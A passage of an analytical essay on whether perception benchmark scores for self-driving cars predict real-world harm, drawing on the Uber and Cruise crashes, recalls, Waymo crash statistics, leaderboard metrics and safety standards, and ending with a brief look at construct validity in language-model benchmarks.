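|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4.1 m/s² |
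| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

The sensors detected her while gentle braking would still have been enough, and the system kept tracking something at her position until the impact. But each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and dropped her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking across the road. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

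Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited how fast it could increase to 5 m/s² per second. Under both limits, stopping from the car's speed of about 72 km/h takes roughly 42 m, so the system's last chance to stop in time came about 2.2 s before impact. At that moment, it was classifying Herzberg as a bicycle and predicting that she would travel along the next lane. When it recognised the emergency a second later, it suppressed braking for one more second, as Uber had designed it to. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber did not allow it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

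Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because it worried about false alarms. Phantom detections can therefore cause harm even on drives where none occur, if engineers respond to them by making the car slower to react to real objects. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to move out of its path. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.

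Frame-by-frame accuracy would have recorded a failure here. Suppose the detector reports ten times a second and annotators label Herzberg as a pedestrian. A benchmark that scores each class separately counts her as a missed pedestrian 56 times, and in most of those frames it also counts a false detection of a vehicle or bicycle. If the labels include the bicycle she was pushing, some of those detections count as correct. In a test set with 50,000 labelled pedestrians, the misses lower recall by about 0.1 percentage points, the same amount as 56 misses of people standing on distant pavements.

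A score that ignored class would have given nearly the opposite result, a long run of hits. Neither that score nor pedestrian AP measures switching between classes. A detector that always labeled the pedestrian a bicycle would get the same pedestrian AP as one that kept changing its label, but with a steady label Uber's software would at least have kept her position history.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to Fortune (2019), the company told NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate and covers many changes at once. But keeping the history is a change to tracking, so it could have altered the outcome without changing the detector's mAP.

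### The San Francisco crash

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) filed its investigators' findings with a California regulator, including a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in those documents into one.

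The robotaxi tracked the pedestrian for 36 seconds and lost her 0.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her. In its public summary, Cruise stressed that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked her and the Nissan before that first collision. The car had also predicted paths for the two that were consistent with a collision, but its planning software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

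The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 s before it reached her, when it was 6.5 m away and travelling at about 30 km/h. Exponent calculated that braking could have prevented contact only if the system had commanded it by that moment. The system issued the command half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle, because it was no longer tracking her reliably as a pedestrian.

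Exponent and Koopman judge this delay differently. Exponent compares the car with a human driver, who would need 1.1 to 1.6 s to react and so would probably have hit her too. Koopman holds the car to the fast reactions that the industry advertises. He also objects that the car accelerated the whole time she was crossing its own lane, because its prediction model predicted she would be gone before it arrived. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the detector worked correctly until the Nissan struck her.

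The worst error was recording a frontal impact as a side impact. According to the passage of Exponent's analysis quoted by The Autopian, the lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg just before contact, so the collision software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over. A mislabelled lane edge in its map also kept the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane. It set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera captured her legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The car finally stopped only because one wheel was slipping against her body.

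A benchmark would have scored this detector highly on this pedestrian, because even if it missed her in every frame of the final two seconds, its recall over the 38 seconds before impact would be 95%. Better classification wouldn't have prevented the dragging, since the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Her position over a few frames, at almost no distance from the car, was what mattered. Inverse-distance weighting would make those frames count heavily, but recordings of ordinary driving are unlikely to contain a person under the car. A metric based on the braking needed to avoid a collision doesn't apply after the collision has happened.

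Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation after that statement, when Cruise had already ceased operations (NHTSA, 2025).

### What went wrong in other recalls and investigations

Recall filings usually explain a defect in a few sentences, so sorting them by mechanism involves some guesswork.

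The most likely cases of missed objects involve poor visibility or thin obstacles. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 robotaxis after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA (2026) sorted 144 single-driver frontal crashes of automated vehicles, most of them with the automated system driving, and found that 77% were with stationary or other objects, including debris, chains and gate arms. Pedestrians and animals made up 15%, and parked vehicles 8%. KITTI ranks detectors on cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so a detector could rank first and still miss most of what these vehicles hit. These percentages don't account for severity,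 however, and scraping a gate arm usually does far less harm than hitting a person.

The Tempe crash remains the clearest example of a system misclassifying an object. In a milder case, Waymo issued a recall in June 2024 after an empty robotaxi drove into a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. The system had detected the pole but rated it as something that would cause little damage.

**Objects detected but misjudged.** In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software mispredicted where it would go. The software may have drawn a perfect box around the pickup in every frame, but detection scores don't measure predictions of where an object will go.

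**Objects detected but handled wrongly.** This category partly covers Cruise's pullover manoeuvre and probably also covers an incident in which a Waymo robotaxi tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

The largest open case of 2026 is hard to classify. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) attributes the recall to software that could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

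California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, after three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month it filed two recalls, one over closed lanes, which had no final fix yet, and another over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counted 11 entries into closed lanes. It gave the number of recalled vehicles as 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cited a report of 3,871.

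None of these accounts shows whether the cars failed to detect the cones and signs or detected them but failed to infer that the lane was closed. Only the first failure would lower a detection score, because the score measures how well a detector draws boxes around objects such as cones, not whether the system infers that a lane is closed.

### Phantom braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Complaints alone can't show what caused the braking or how often it went unreported.

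In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA (2024) examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that the company's vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user (a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists). That is about one crash per 760 events, but the agency selected events by how hard the car braked, whether or not it needed to, so the crash rate for needless braking alone is unknown.

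Cruise gave three possible causes in its recall: a wrong prediction of what someone following closely would do, less precise sensing at such short range, and a mistaken reaction to a perceived risk ahead. Phantom objects, which precision counts as false positives, could explain only part of this. The harm also depended on who was behind the car, but False Speed Reduction, the measure Kaul and colleagues proposed for phantoms, would give a needless stop the same score on an empty road as in front of a motorcycle.

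### How often driverless fleets crash

Case files can't show how common such failures are. Estimating that requires crash counts and miles driven, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough of both. Its safety page gives percentage reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided relative to human drivers. According to EVwire, the March 2026 update covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver and compares them with human driving on the same surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

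The published figures, 47 fewer serious crashes and a 94% reduction, imply a human benchmark of about 50 crashes and about 3 for Waymo. The 95% intervals below assume that Waymo's counts vary randomly (Poisson) and that the benchmark is exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 50 | 0.01 (0.003–0.04) | 94% (82–99%) |
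| Airbag deployment | 67 | 372 | 0.30 (0.24–0.39) | 82% (77–86%) |
| Any injury | 155 | 862 | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) | 82% (79–85%) |

In a later update of the page, Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

These are the company's own comparisons, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, broadly supports them. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes from the reports that companies file with NHTSA, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate of about 4 per million, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 59% to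 75% that accounts only for chance. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The check isn't fully independent, since both the crash reports and the mileage came from Waymo.

The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also criticised the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. Comparisons with human drivers are also difficult, because people leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. The result therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would have reported, and the interval above doesn't include that uncertainty.

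Waymo's cars very likely crash less than human drivers on the streets where they operate. But the human benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and a fleet-wide average can hide a specific weakness. For example, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents involving closed lanes, so the failures that got its cars banned from California's freeways did not raise its crash rate.

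### Why serious harm is slow to measure

The most serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet produces few of them. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its September 2025 comparisons because its cars had driven too few miles there. By June 2026, its cars had had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same miles, according to Waymo figures quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of having no serious crashes over those miles.

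Comparing two versions of a perception model is much harder than comparing Waymo with human drivers, where the difference is so large. Suppose version B causes 20% fewer injury crashes than version A, and A has Waymo's current rate of 0.70 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version must drive far enough for A to have about 350 injury crashes, which is 500 million miles. Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, so testing both versions would take almost five years if they split the miles evenly. Detecting the same 20% reduction in serious crashes, which occur at a rate of 3 per 220 million miles, would require 26 billion miles per version and take about 250 years.

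Even this estimate is optimistic, because most crashes don't involve perception errors. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. If detection errors contribute to a tenth of injury crashes and a better detector prevents half of those, total injury crashes fall by only 5%, and each version must drive nearly 9 billion miles to show the difference. Any company will have replaced both versions long before they have driven that far.

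Less serious events accumulate much faster than collisions. In its investigation of Cruise vehicles' behavior around pedestrians, NHTSA counted 1,113 reports of a conflict with a pedestrian and five collisions. A fleet operator could compare two detectors by conflicts in a small fraction of the miles needed to compare them by collisions, provided that fewer conflicts mean fewer collisions.

### From a model's score to its crash rate

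No public study appears to link a perception model's benchmark score to the crash rate of the cars that use it. Waymo publishes crashes and miles for its fleet as a whole but doesn't break the rates down by detector. Academic detectors have benchmark scores, but no fleet uses them, so they have no crash rates to compare.

A direct test would need the detection scores of several software versions on one fixed set of recordings, the miles each version drove on each type of road, and a record of every crash, with its severity and a judgement of whether perception contributed. It would also need to separate the detector's effect from the effects of other changes. If a company improves its detector and its planner every few months, mAP will rise while crashes fall, and the two will correlate strongly even if the planner caused the entire reduction. The cleanest solution is to give all cars the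 same planner and randomly assign each car one of two detectors.

A company could learn something sooner by using the sensor data it already stores. It could run a detector on the seconds before each crash and on ordinary drives at similar places and times, then check whether the errors that lower mAP are more common before crashes. With a few hundred crashes, this might show which errors deserve more weight. It would be less fair for comparing an old detector with a new one, because the sample includes the crashes the old detector failed to prevent but leaves out the collisions it prevented and the new one might not.

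## Which benchmarks, companies and regulators use task-aware metrics

None of the main detection benchmarks (KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and Argoverse 2) ranks entries by a metric that weights errors by their effect on driving. Their rules contain some adjustments intended to reflect driving, and nuScenes has calculated PKL alongside its main score since 2020.

### The scores that order the leaderboards

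| Leaderboard | Ranking score | Adjustments relevant to driving |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | AP for each class | leaves out objects that are small, mostly hidden or largely outside the image |
| nuScenes | NDS | position, size, heading, speed and attributes |
| Waymo, all sensors | heading-weighted mAP | heading |
| Waymo, cameras only | LET-3D-APL | tolerates depth errors that grow with distance |
| Argoverse 2 | Composite Detection Score | position, size and heading; objects up to 150 m away |

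No score in the table gives an object more weight because it is in the ego vehicle's path or closing on it fast.

KITTI has separate tests for boxes in the image, in 3D and from above, and all three match boxes by overlap, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*. For boxes in the image, cvlibs ranks methods on objects of "moderate" difficulty, which are at least 25 pixels tall, at most partly hidden, and no more than 30% cut off by the edge of the image. The height limit is a crude distance filter. KITTI's cameras have a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a car 1.5 m tall is 25 pixels tall in the image at 720 × 1.5/25 = 43 m. In town, that leaves plenty of room to stop. At 28 m/s (100 km/h), a vehicle that first detects a stationary car at 43 m has to brake at about 11 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver. The other two limits exclude some nearby hazards, such as a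 pedestrian mostly hidden behind a parked van, or a car so close that half of it is out of frame.

The main Waymo leaderboard uses the heading-weighted score that Sun and colleagues introduced. Waymo's *3D Detection* page averages it over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and includes objects with as few as one lidar point. A hit whose heading is wrong by an angle e is meant to count as 1 − e/180°, so a car detected facing backwards gets no credit. (The page prints the formula without the "1 −", which would give that car full credit.) A heading error of 10° reduces the credit by only 6%. But if a planner extrapolates a car's movement along that heading at 14 m/s, its predicted position after 2 s will be almost 5 m to the side of the true one, which is more than a lane's width. The score rewards accurate headings, which planners need, but the size of the penalty isn't based on how much heading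 error a planner can tolerate.

Waymo made a larger change for detectors without lidar. Cameras estimate direction well but depth poorly, so many reasonable boxes count as misses under the usual overlap rule. Waymo's *3D Camera-Only Detection* page describes a rule that accepts an error along the line of sight of up to 10% of the object's distance. The benchmark slides the box along that line to the best position, checks the overlap there, and reduces the credit in proportion to the error. Suppose a 4 m car is 50 m ahead and the detector places it at 52 m. Without the shift, the overlap (IoU) is 0.33, which is a clear miss. Waymo's rule allows an error of up to 5 m at that distance, so the shifted box counts as a hit and earns 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 of full credit.

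Accepting a 2 m error at 50 m is sensible for a planner, since the braking needed to stop from 14 m/s differs by less than 0.1 m/s² between 50 and 52 m. At 10 m the same error would exceed the limit and count as a miss. But the rule applies the same tolerance to a box that is too far away as to one that is too near, although only the first can make a car brake too late. The choice of rule also affects how detectors rank. *LET-3D-AP*, the paper that proposed this rule, reports that camera detectors can outperform popular lidar detectors under the tolerant scores.

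The ranking metric in Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* guide is the Composite Detection Score. Like NDS, it combines average precision with the accuracy of matched detections, but it doesn't score velocity estimates. The benchmark's 26 classes include construction cones, wheelchairs, strollers and dogs, so a detector can't score well by detecting only cars. It counts objects up to 150 m away. At 30 m/s, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs about 144 m to stop, so a benchmark for motorway driving has good reason to count distant objects, to which inverse-distance weighting would give almost no weight.

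### What became of PKL

PKL received more early support than most proposed metrics. Philion and colleagues announced an evaluation server with the original paper in 2020. In *Implementing Planning KL-Divergence*, the same year, Philion presented a software package for calculating PKL, reported that nuScenes was adding it to its detection leaderboard, and hoped that other leaderboards would follow.

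nuScenes did add it. In their 2025 retrospective on the dataset, Fong and colleagues confirm that the detection task has also measured PKL since a 2020 update. But NDS remains the primary score, and the rules of KITTI, Waymo and Argoverse list no planner-based metric. When Fong and colleagues review the progress of nuScenes detectors, they do it in NDS. The gap between a leading lidar method and a leading method using cameras and radar, for example, fell from 22.4 points to 8.1 in three years. Whether it also narrowed in PKL, they don't say.

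The nuScenes tracking task also measures how long a tracker takes to start tracking an object after it first appears, and the longest gap during which the tracker loses it, but the leaderboard ranks trackers by average tracking accuracy. Both measures would have been informative about the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. Fong and colleagues call the longest gap highly relevant for driving, because losing an object for several seconds is worse than losing it briefly many times.

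A secondary metric probably has little influence on what researchers try to improve. KITTI publishes results by class and difficulty without an overall score, and Fong and colleagues observe that most papers compare only the "moderate" car result. nuScenes avoided this by choosing one main score, but researchers can easily ignore anything outside that score, including PKL.

### Challenges have moved on to driving

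The organisers of these competitions have largely turned to other tasks. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists perception challenges for every year from 2020 to 2024 but none for 2025. The 2025 challenges covered end-to-end driving, scenario generation, interaction prediction and simulated road users (Waymo, 2025). The company held no formal challenges in 2026, although its leaderboards stayed open.

Argoverse's *AV2 2024 Unified Detection, Tracking, and Forecasting Challenge Announcement* (2024) combined detection with tracking and forecasting, but still ranked the detection part by the Composite Detection Score. NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) is about reasoning in unusual driving situations. In September, Motional (2026), the company behind nuScenes, released a dataset for training end-to-end systems on rare scenarios.

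The 2025 end-to-end challenge shows what replaced detection scores. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page describes 4,021 recorded segments of rare events, such as construction zones during a marathon or a person falling off a scooter. The planner sees camera images, the car's past movement and the route, and predicts its path for the next 5 s. For each test scene, human raters have scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. If the planner's path stays within set distances of the nearest rated path, it receives that path's score. Otherwise the score falls steeply:

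score = rating × 0.1^(error/limit − 1), but at least 4

Suppose the nearest path has a rating of 9. A plan that exceeds the limit by 20% scores 9 × 0.1^0.2 = 5.7, and one that exceeds it by more than about 35% gets the minimum of 4. This score depends on the quality of the driving decision, unlike any detection score, and allows more than one good answer, unlike displacement error. But because of the minimum, a plan that hits the person on the ground can score 4, the same as a harmless plan that resembles none of the three paths. A plan that closely follows a path rated 2 scores only 2, so it can score lower than a plan the raters never considered.

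The rater score is still open-loop and has the usual weaknesses of open-loop metrics. It also can't show whether poor perception caused a bad plan. Anyone who wants to improve a detector is left with the old scores, which organisers have less reason to revise now that the task has changed.

### What companies publish

Company researchers did much of the work on task-aware metrics. A team from NVIDIA and its academic partners developed PKL, and Motional researchers helped re-score the nuScenes leaderboard with it. Researchers at Waymo and Google proposed inverse-distance weighting with a planner-oriented matching rule, and QCraft researchers proposed TIP. Kaul and three colleagues proposed effort-based metrics, and two of the four work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company.

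These papers show that companies take the problem seriously, but they are weak evidence that any company uses such a metric to decide which detector to install. Waymo's researchers published inverse-distance weighting in 2021, yet its public leaderboard still ranks entries by heading-weighted mAP. The company may use something quite different internally, where it has one planner, its own vehicles and a record of their failures. Its main public safety evidence is the crash rate of the whole fleet, which includes the effect of every component.

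Developers also depend less on a single number than leaderboards do. A metric too crude to rank detectors may still be adequate for finding failures worth a closer look, a use Kaul and colleagues recommend.

### What standards and regulations ask for

Safety standards start from the safety of the whole vehicle and work back to its components. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian against low sun. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and to justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends similar reasoning to machine-learning components. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim.

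None of the three sets a required mAP, NDS or PKL score. A developer could use any of these scores as evidence, but would have to explain why a given value means the vehicle is safe enough. This is hard to do with mAP, and a task-aware metric makes it easier only if its weights match that vehicle's hazards.

Regulations and consumer tests measure what the vehicle does. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, comes closest to the formulas behind criticality metrics. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

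Δv/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where Δv is the closing speed. Multiplying by Δv turns this into a distance, and the result is the braking formula of Kaul and colleagues with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.35 s. At a closing speed of 14 m/s, the car has to avoid the collision if the other vehicle cuts in more than about 21 m ahead. The regulation uses the formula to decide which collisions the whole car must avoid, whereas Kaul and colleagues use it to score a detector's errors. It does contain one direct requirement for perception: for a top speed of 60 km/h, the system must detect road users at least 46 m ahead.

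Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European consumers, drives them at dummy vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It awards points according to whether the car avoids the impact or how much it slows down, and does not score the car's internal bounding boxes. In one test, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars. KITTI's ranking excludes a child in that position while they are mostly hidden.

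The US rule on automatic emergency braking that NHTSA issued in 2024 tests whether the whole vehicle fails to brake when it should or brakes when it shouldn't. The car must avoid hitting other vehicles and pedestrian dummies, and it must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when driving between two parked cars. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles addresses harm more directly, with an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Converting a detection score into such a figure requires knowing how the rest of the vehicle responds to detection errors.

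Some policy documents don't clearly separate detection performance from driving safety. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists NDS as a metric that directly supports "Safety" because it measures how well a system detects objects. Detection is necessary for safety, but a better NDS is evidence about the detector, not proof that the car will brake or that the missed objects were harmless.

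Scripted vehicle tests measure the outcome that matters, but only in a small number of known situations. A car can pass all of them with a detector that fails on a rarer kind of obstacle, so a developer still needs component scores from large and varied recordings.

### Why adoption has been slow

The most common objection to PKL is that it depends on a planner. This is a serious objection for a public leaderboard, whose entries may be used in many different cars. But it can't fully explain why none of these benchmarks ranks entries by PKL, because none ranks them by inverse-distance weighting either, which needs no planner and takes a few lines of code.

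Hand-set values are another obstacle. Kaul and colleagues list eleven parameters, including a reaction time, a safety margin and several limits on acceleration, and each can change which errors count as critical. PKL has fewer, but even its confidence threshold can decide the winner. Guo and colleagues varied the threshold for cars and obtained these median PKL values, where lower is better:

| Threshold for cars | MEGVII | Noah |
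|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.60 |

MEGVII ranks ahead of Noah at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, and Noah ranks ahead in between. A leaderboard could settle the order by using each detector's best threshold, which puts Noah ahead, 0.64 to 0.77. Accuracy metrics also rely on arbitrary values, such as KITTI's 70% overlap, Waymo's 10% depth tolerance and the half weight that NDS gives mAP. Nobody derived these values from crash data, and researchers accept them because everyone uses the same ones.

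Organisers hesitate to replace a score because new results would no longer be comparable with old ones, but they could add a second score without that problem. When KITTI changed how it sampled the precision-recall curve in 2019, it archived the old leaderboards and continued the benchmark. Keeping submissions also makes it possible to calculate a new score for old entries, as Guo and colleagues did for the entire nuScenes leaderboard. Results that exist only in published papers are harder to convert.

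Closed-loop testing took Schreier and colleagues three days per detector, so it is reasonable for a benchmark not to run it on every submission. Time is a weak objection to open-loop metrics such as PKL or inverse-distance AP, because the benchmark already has the boxes, labels and map.

Lack of proof is probably the strongest reason. When nuScenes added PKL, the main evidence for it was the survey of crowdworkers. The later CARLA experiment by Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL, and its good result for inverse-distance weighting comes from a single planner. Fong and colleagues cite that experiment in support of NDS, but NDS's lead over mAP could easily be due to chance. As of 2026, there is still no well-supported answer to which metric better ranks detectors by safety for most cars.

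Benchmark designers seem to change a metric when its fault is visible in the results. nuScenes matched boxes by centre distance because overlap gave camera-based detectors zero on small classes such as pedestrians and bicycles, and Waymo tolerated depth errors because the old rule counted usable camera detections as failures. But a score that gives too little weight to a missed car in the ego vehicle's lane still produces a plausible leaderboard, so the fault stays hidden until someone connects the detectors to a planner.

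### The case for keeping simple scores

Even with better evidence for task-aware metrics, there would be good reasons to keep publishing mAP and NDS. They reliably separate good detectors from poor ones, and two laboratories that score the same boxes get the same result. Fong and colleagues point out that NDS can also be broken down, because it is a weighted sum of terms that are each averaged over classes. A researcher whose NDS drops can find out whether the cause was speed estimates for buses or missed bicycles. PKL can't be broken down this way, and because it has no upper limit, it is hard to say whether a difference of 0.1 is large.

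Simple scores also depend on fewer assumptions about how the detector will be used. Fong and colleagues describe growing use of detectors to label recordings automatically, where they can use later frames and don't need to run in real time. For this use, missing a car 60 m behind the recording vehicle matters as much as missing one directly ahead, because the labels may train a system that views the scene from a different position. Even within driving, the planner that overtakes in the oncoming lane needed detections of distant cars, which inverse-distance weighting counts less.

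Plain counts such as mAP are also harder to exploit in one respect. A developer who optimises a detector for a danger-weighted score has an incentive to neglect objects that the formula weights as harmless. If the formula is wrong, the resulting errors will be concentrated where the score doesn't measure them. mAP has blind spots too, but it doesn't give developers an incentive to neglect cars in the next lane.

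## What a benchmark score needs in order to stand for real harm

A detector's mAP measures how well its predicted boxes match labeled objects in recorded data. To serve as evidence about injuries, it needs two further properties, which psychologists first worked out for tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. A score has criterion validity if it predicts a separately measured outcome, such as collisions. It has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats criterion validity as one part of construct validity, but a score can do well on either without the other. mAP would still be a fair measure of detection accuracy even if it didn't predict collisions. And if a company improves its whole driving system with every release, the software's version number will predict a falling crash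 rate without measuring perception.

Someone who goes from "model A scores higher" to "model A will do less harm" relies on six premises:

1. The test cases resemble the situations in which people will use the model.
2. The score weights errors by the harm they do.
3. The test includes rare failures that do severe harm.
4. The rest of the system stays the same when the model changes.
5. The relation between score and harm holds among the best models.
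6. The relation survives once developers optimise for the score.

A strong correlation between benchmark scores and collisions is evidence for the first two premises together, because badly chosen cases or weights would weaken the correlation. But this evidence covers only the models, planners and outcomes tested.

### What the test contains

Most of the frontal crashes that NHTSA categorized involved things that KITTI's ranking leaves out. Sampling ordinary driving more faithfully would only partly help, because most driving is uneventful and even a perfectly representative test set would contain very few dangerous situations.

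A better remedy is to report errors by condition. Suppose detector A misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and detector B misses 2% and 5%. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, A misses 1.9% overall and B misses 2.3%. For a fleet that encounters half its pedestrians at night, A misses 5.5% and B misses 3.5%, so B is the better choice. An operator can work this out from the separate rates but not from the average.

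Weighting errors by severity can help a benchmark score reflect harm. In the CARLA simulator, weighting errors by distance brought mAP closer to collision counts. But severity also depends on what the vehicle is about to do, such as overtake, so no fixed set of weights suits every vehicle. Benchmark organisers can still recalculate the ranking under many plausible sets of weights, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi did. If one detector ranks above another under all of them, the order of that pair doesn't depend on which set is chosen.

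Rare failures are harder to measure because no affordable test set contains enough moments like the last two seconds of the San Francisco crash. If a detector makes no fatal error in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 encounters therefore takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Organisers can collect severe cases from crash reports and near misses, and list each failure next to the average score. This list can expose a dangerous weakness, but it can't give a failure rate because the cases aren't a random sample.

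### What happens around the model

When Zhu and colleagues swapped one planner for another, the ranking of their six detectors changed almost completely. Testing with one fixed planner may also be the wrong test, because a company that installs a new detector will often retrain the planner on its output. The similar collision rates in Hanselmann and colleagues' experiment suggest that this retraining may even out the differences between detectors. A convincing comparison would run every detector with several planners, before and after retraining, and publish the spread of results.

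Among the four best detectors in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, mAP did not predict how often the rule-based planner succeeded. Range restriction could explain much of this, but a buyer still has to choose among the best detectors. Researchers should therefore report the correlation within the top group, with its uncertainty interval. They need about 29 detectors to have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.5 from zero. At the three days per detector that Schreier and colleagues needed, this would take 87 days on one graphics card, which is feasible for a benchmark's organisers.

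Optimising for a score can undo its correlation with harm, even if that correlation was real when researchers measured it. Some planners drove worse after training on an open-loop score. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping some test cases secret. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) keep 70% of the cases private in *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark of medical advice. To see what cheating would look like, they trained two models on the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones, a pattern no other model they tested showed.

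Secret test scenes reveal memorisation, but not whether a model exploits the scoring formula. PDMS doesn't account for driving direction, so a planner that exploits this by driving against traffic will score just as well on secret scenes. To detect this, evaluators need to hold out an outcome that developers can't train on, such as collisions in a private closed-loop test, and check every year whether the public score still predicts it.

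### Whether language-model benchmarks measure what they name

Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often aim to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of these benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

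These are counts of what the papers reported, so the other 47% aren't necessarily invalid. The review gives an example of how a benchmark can go wrong. Examiners setting a mathematics exam without calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam won't predict how the model handles awkward numbers.

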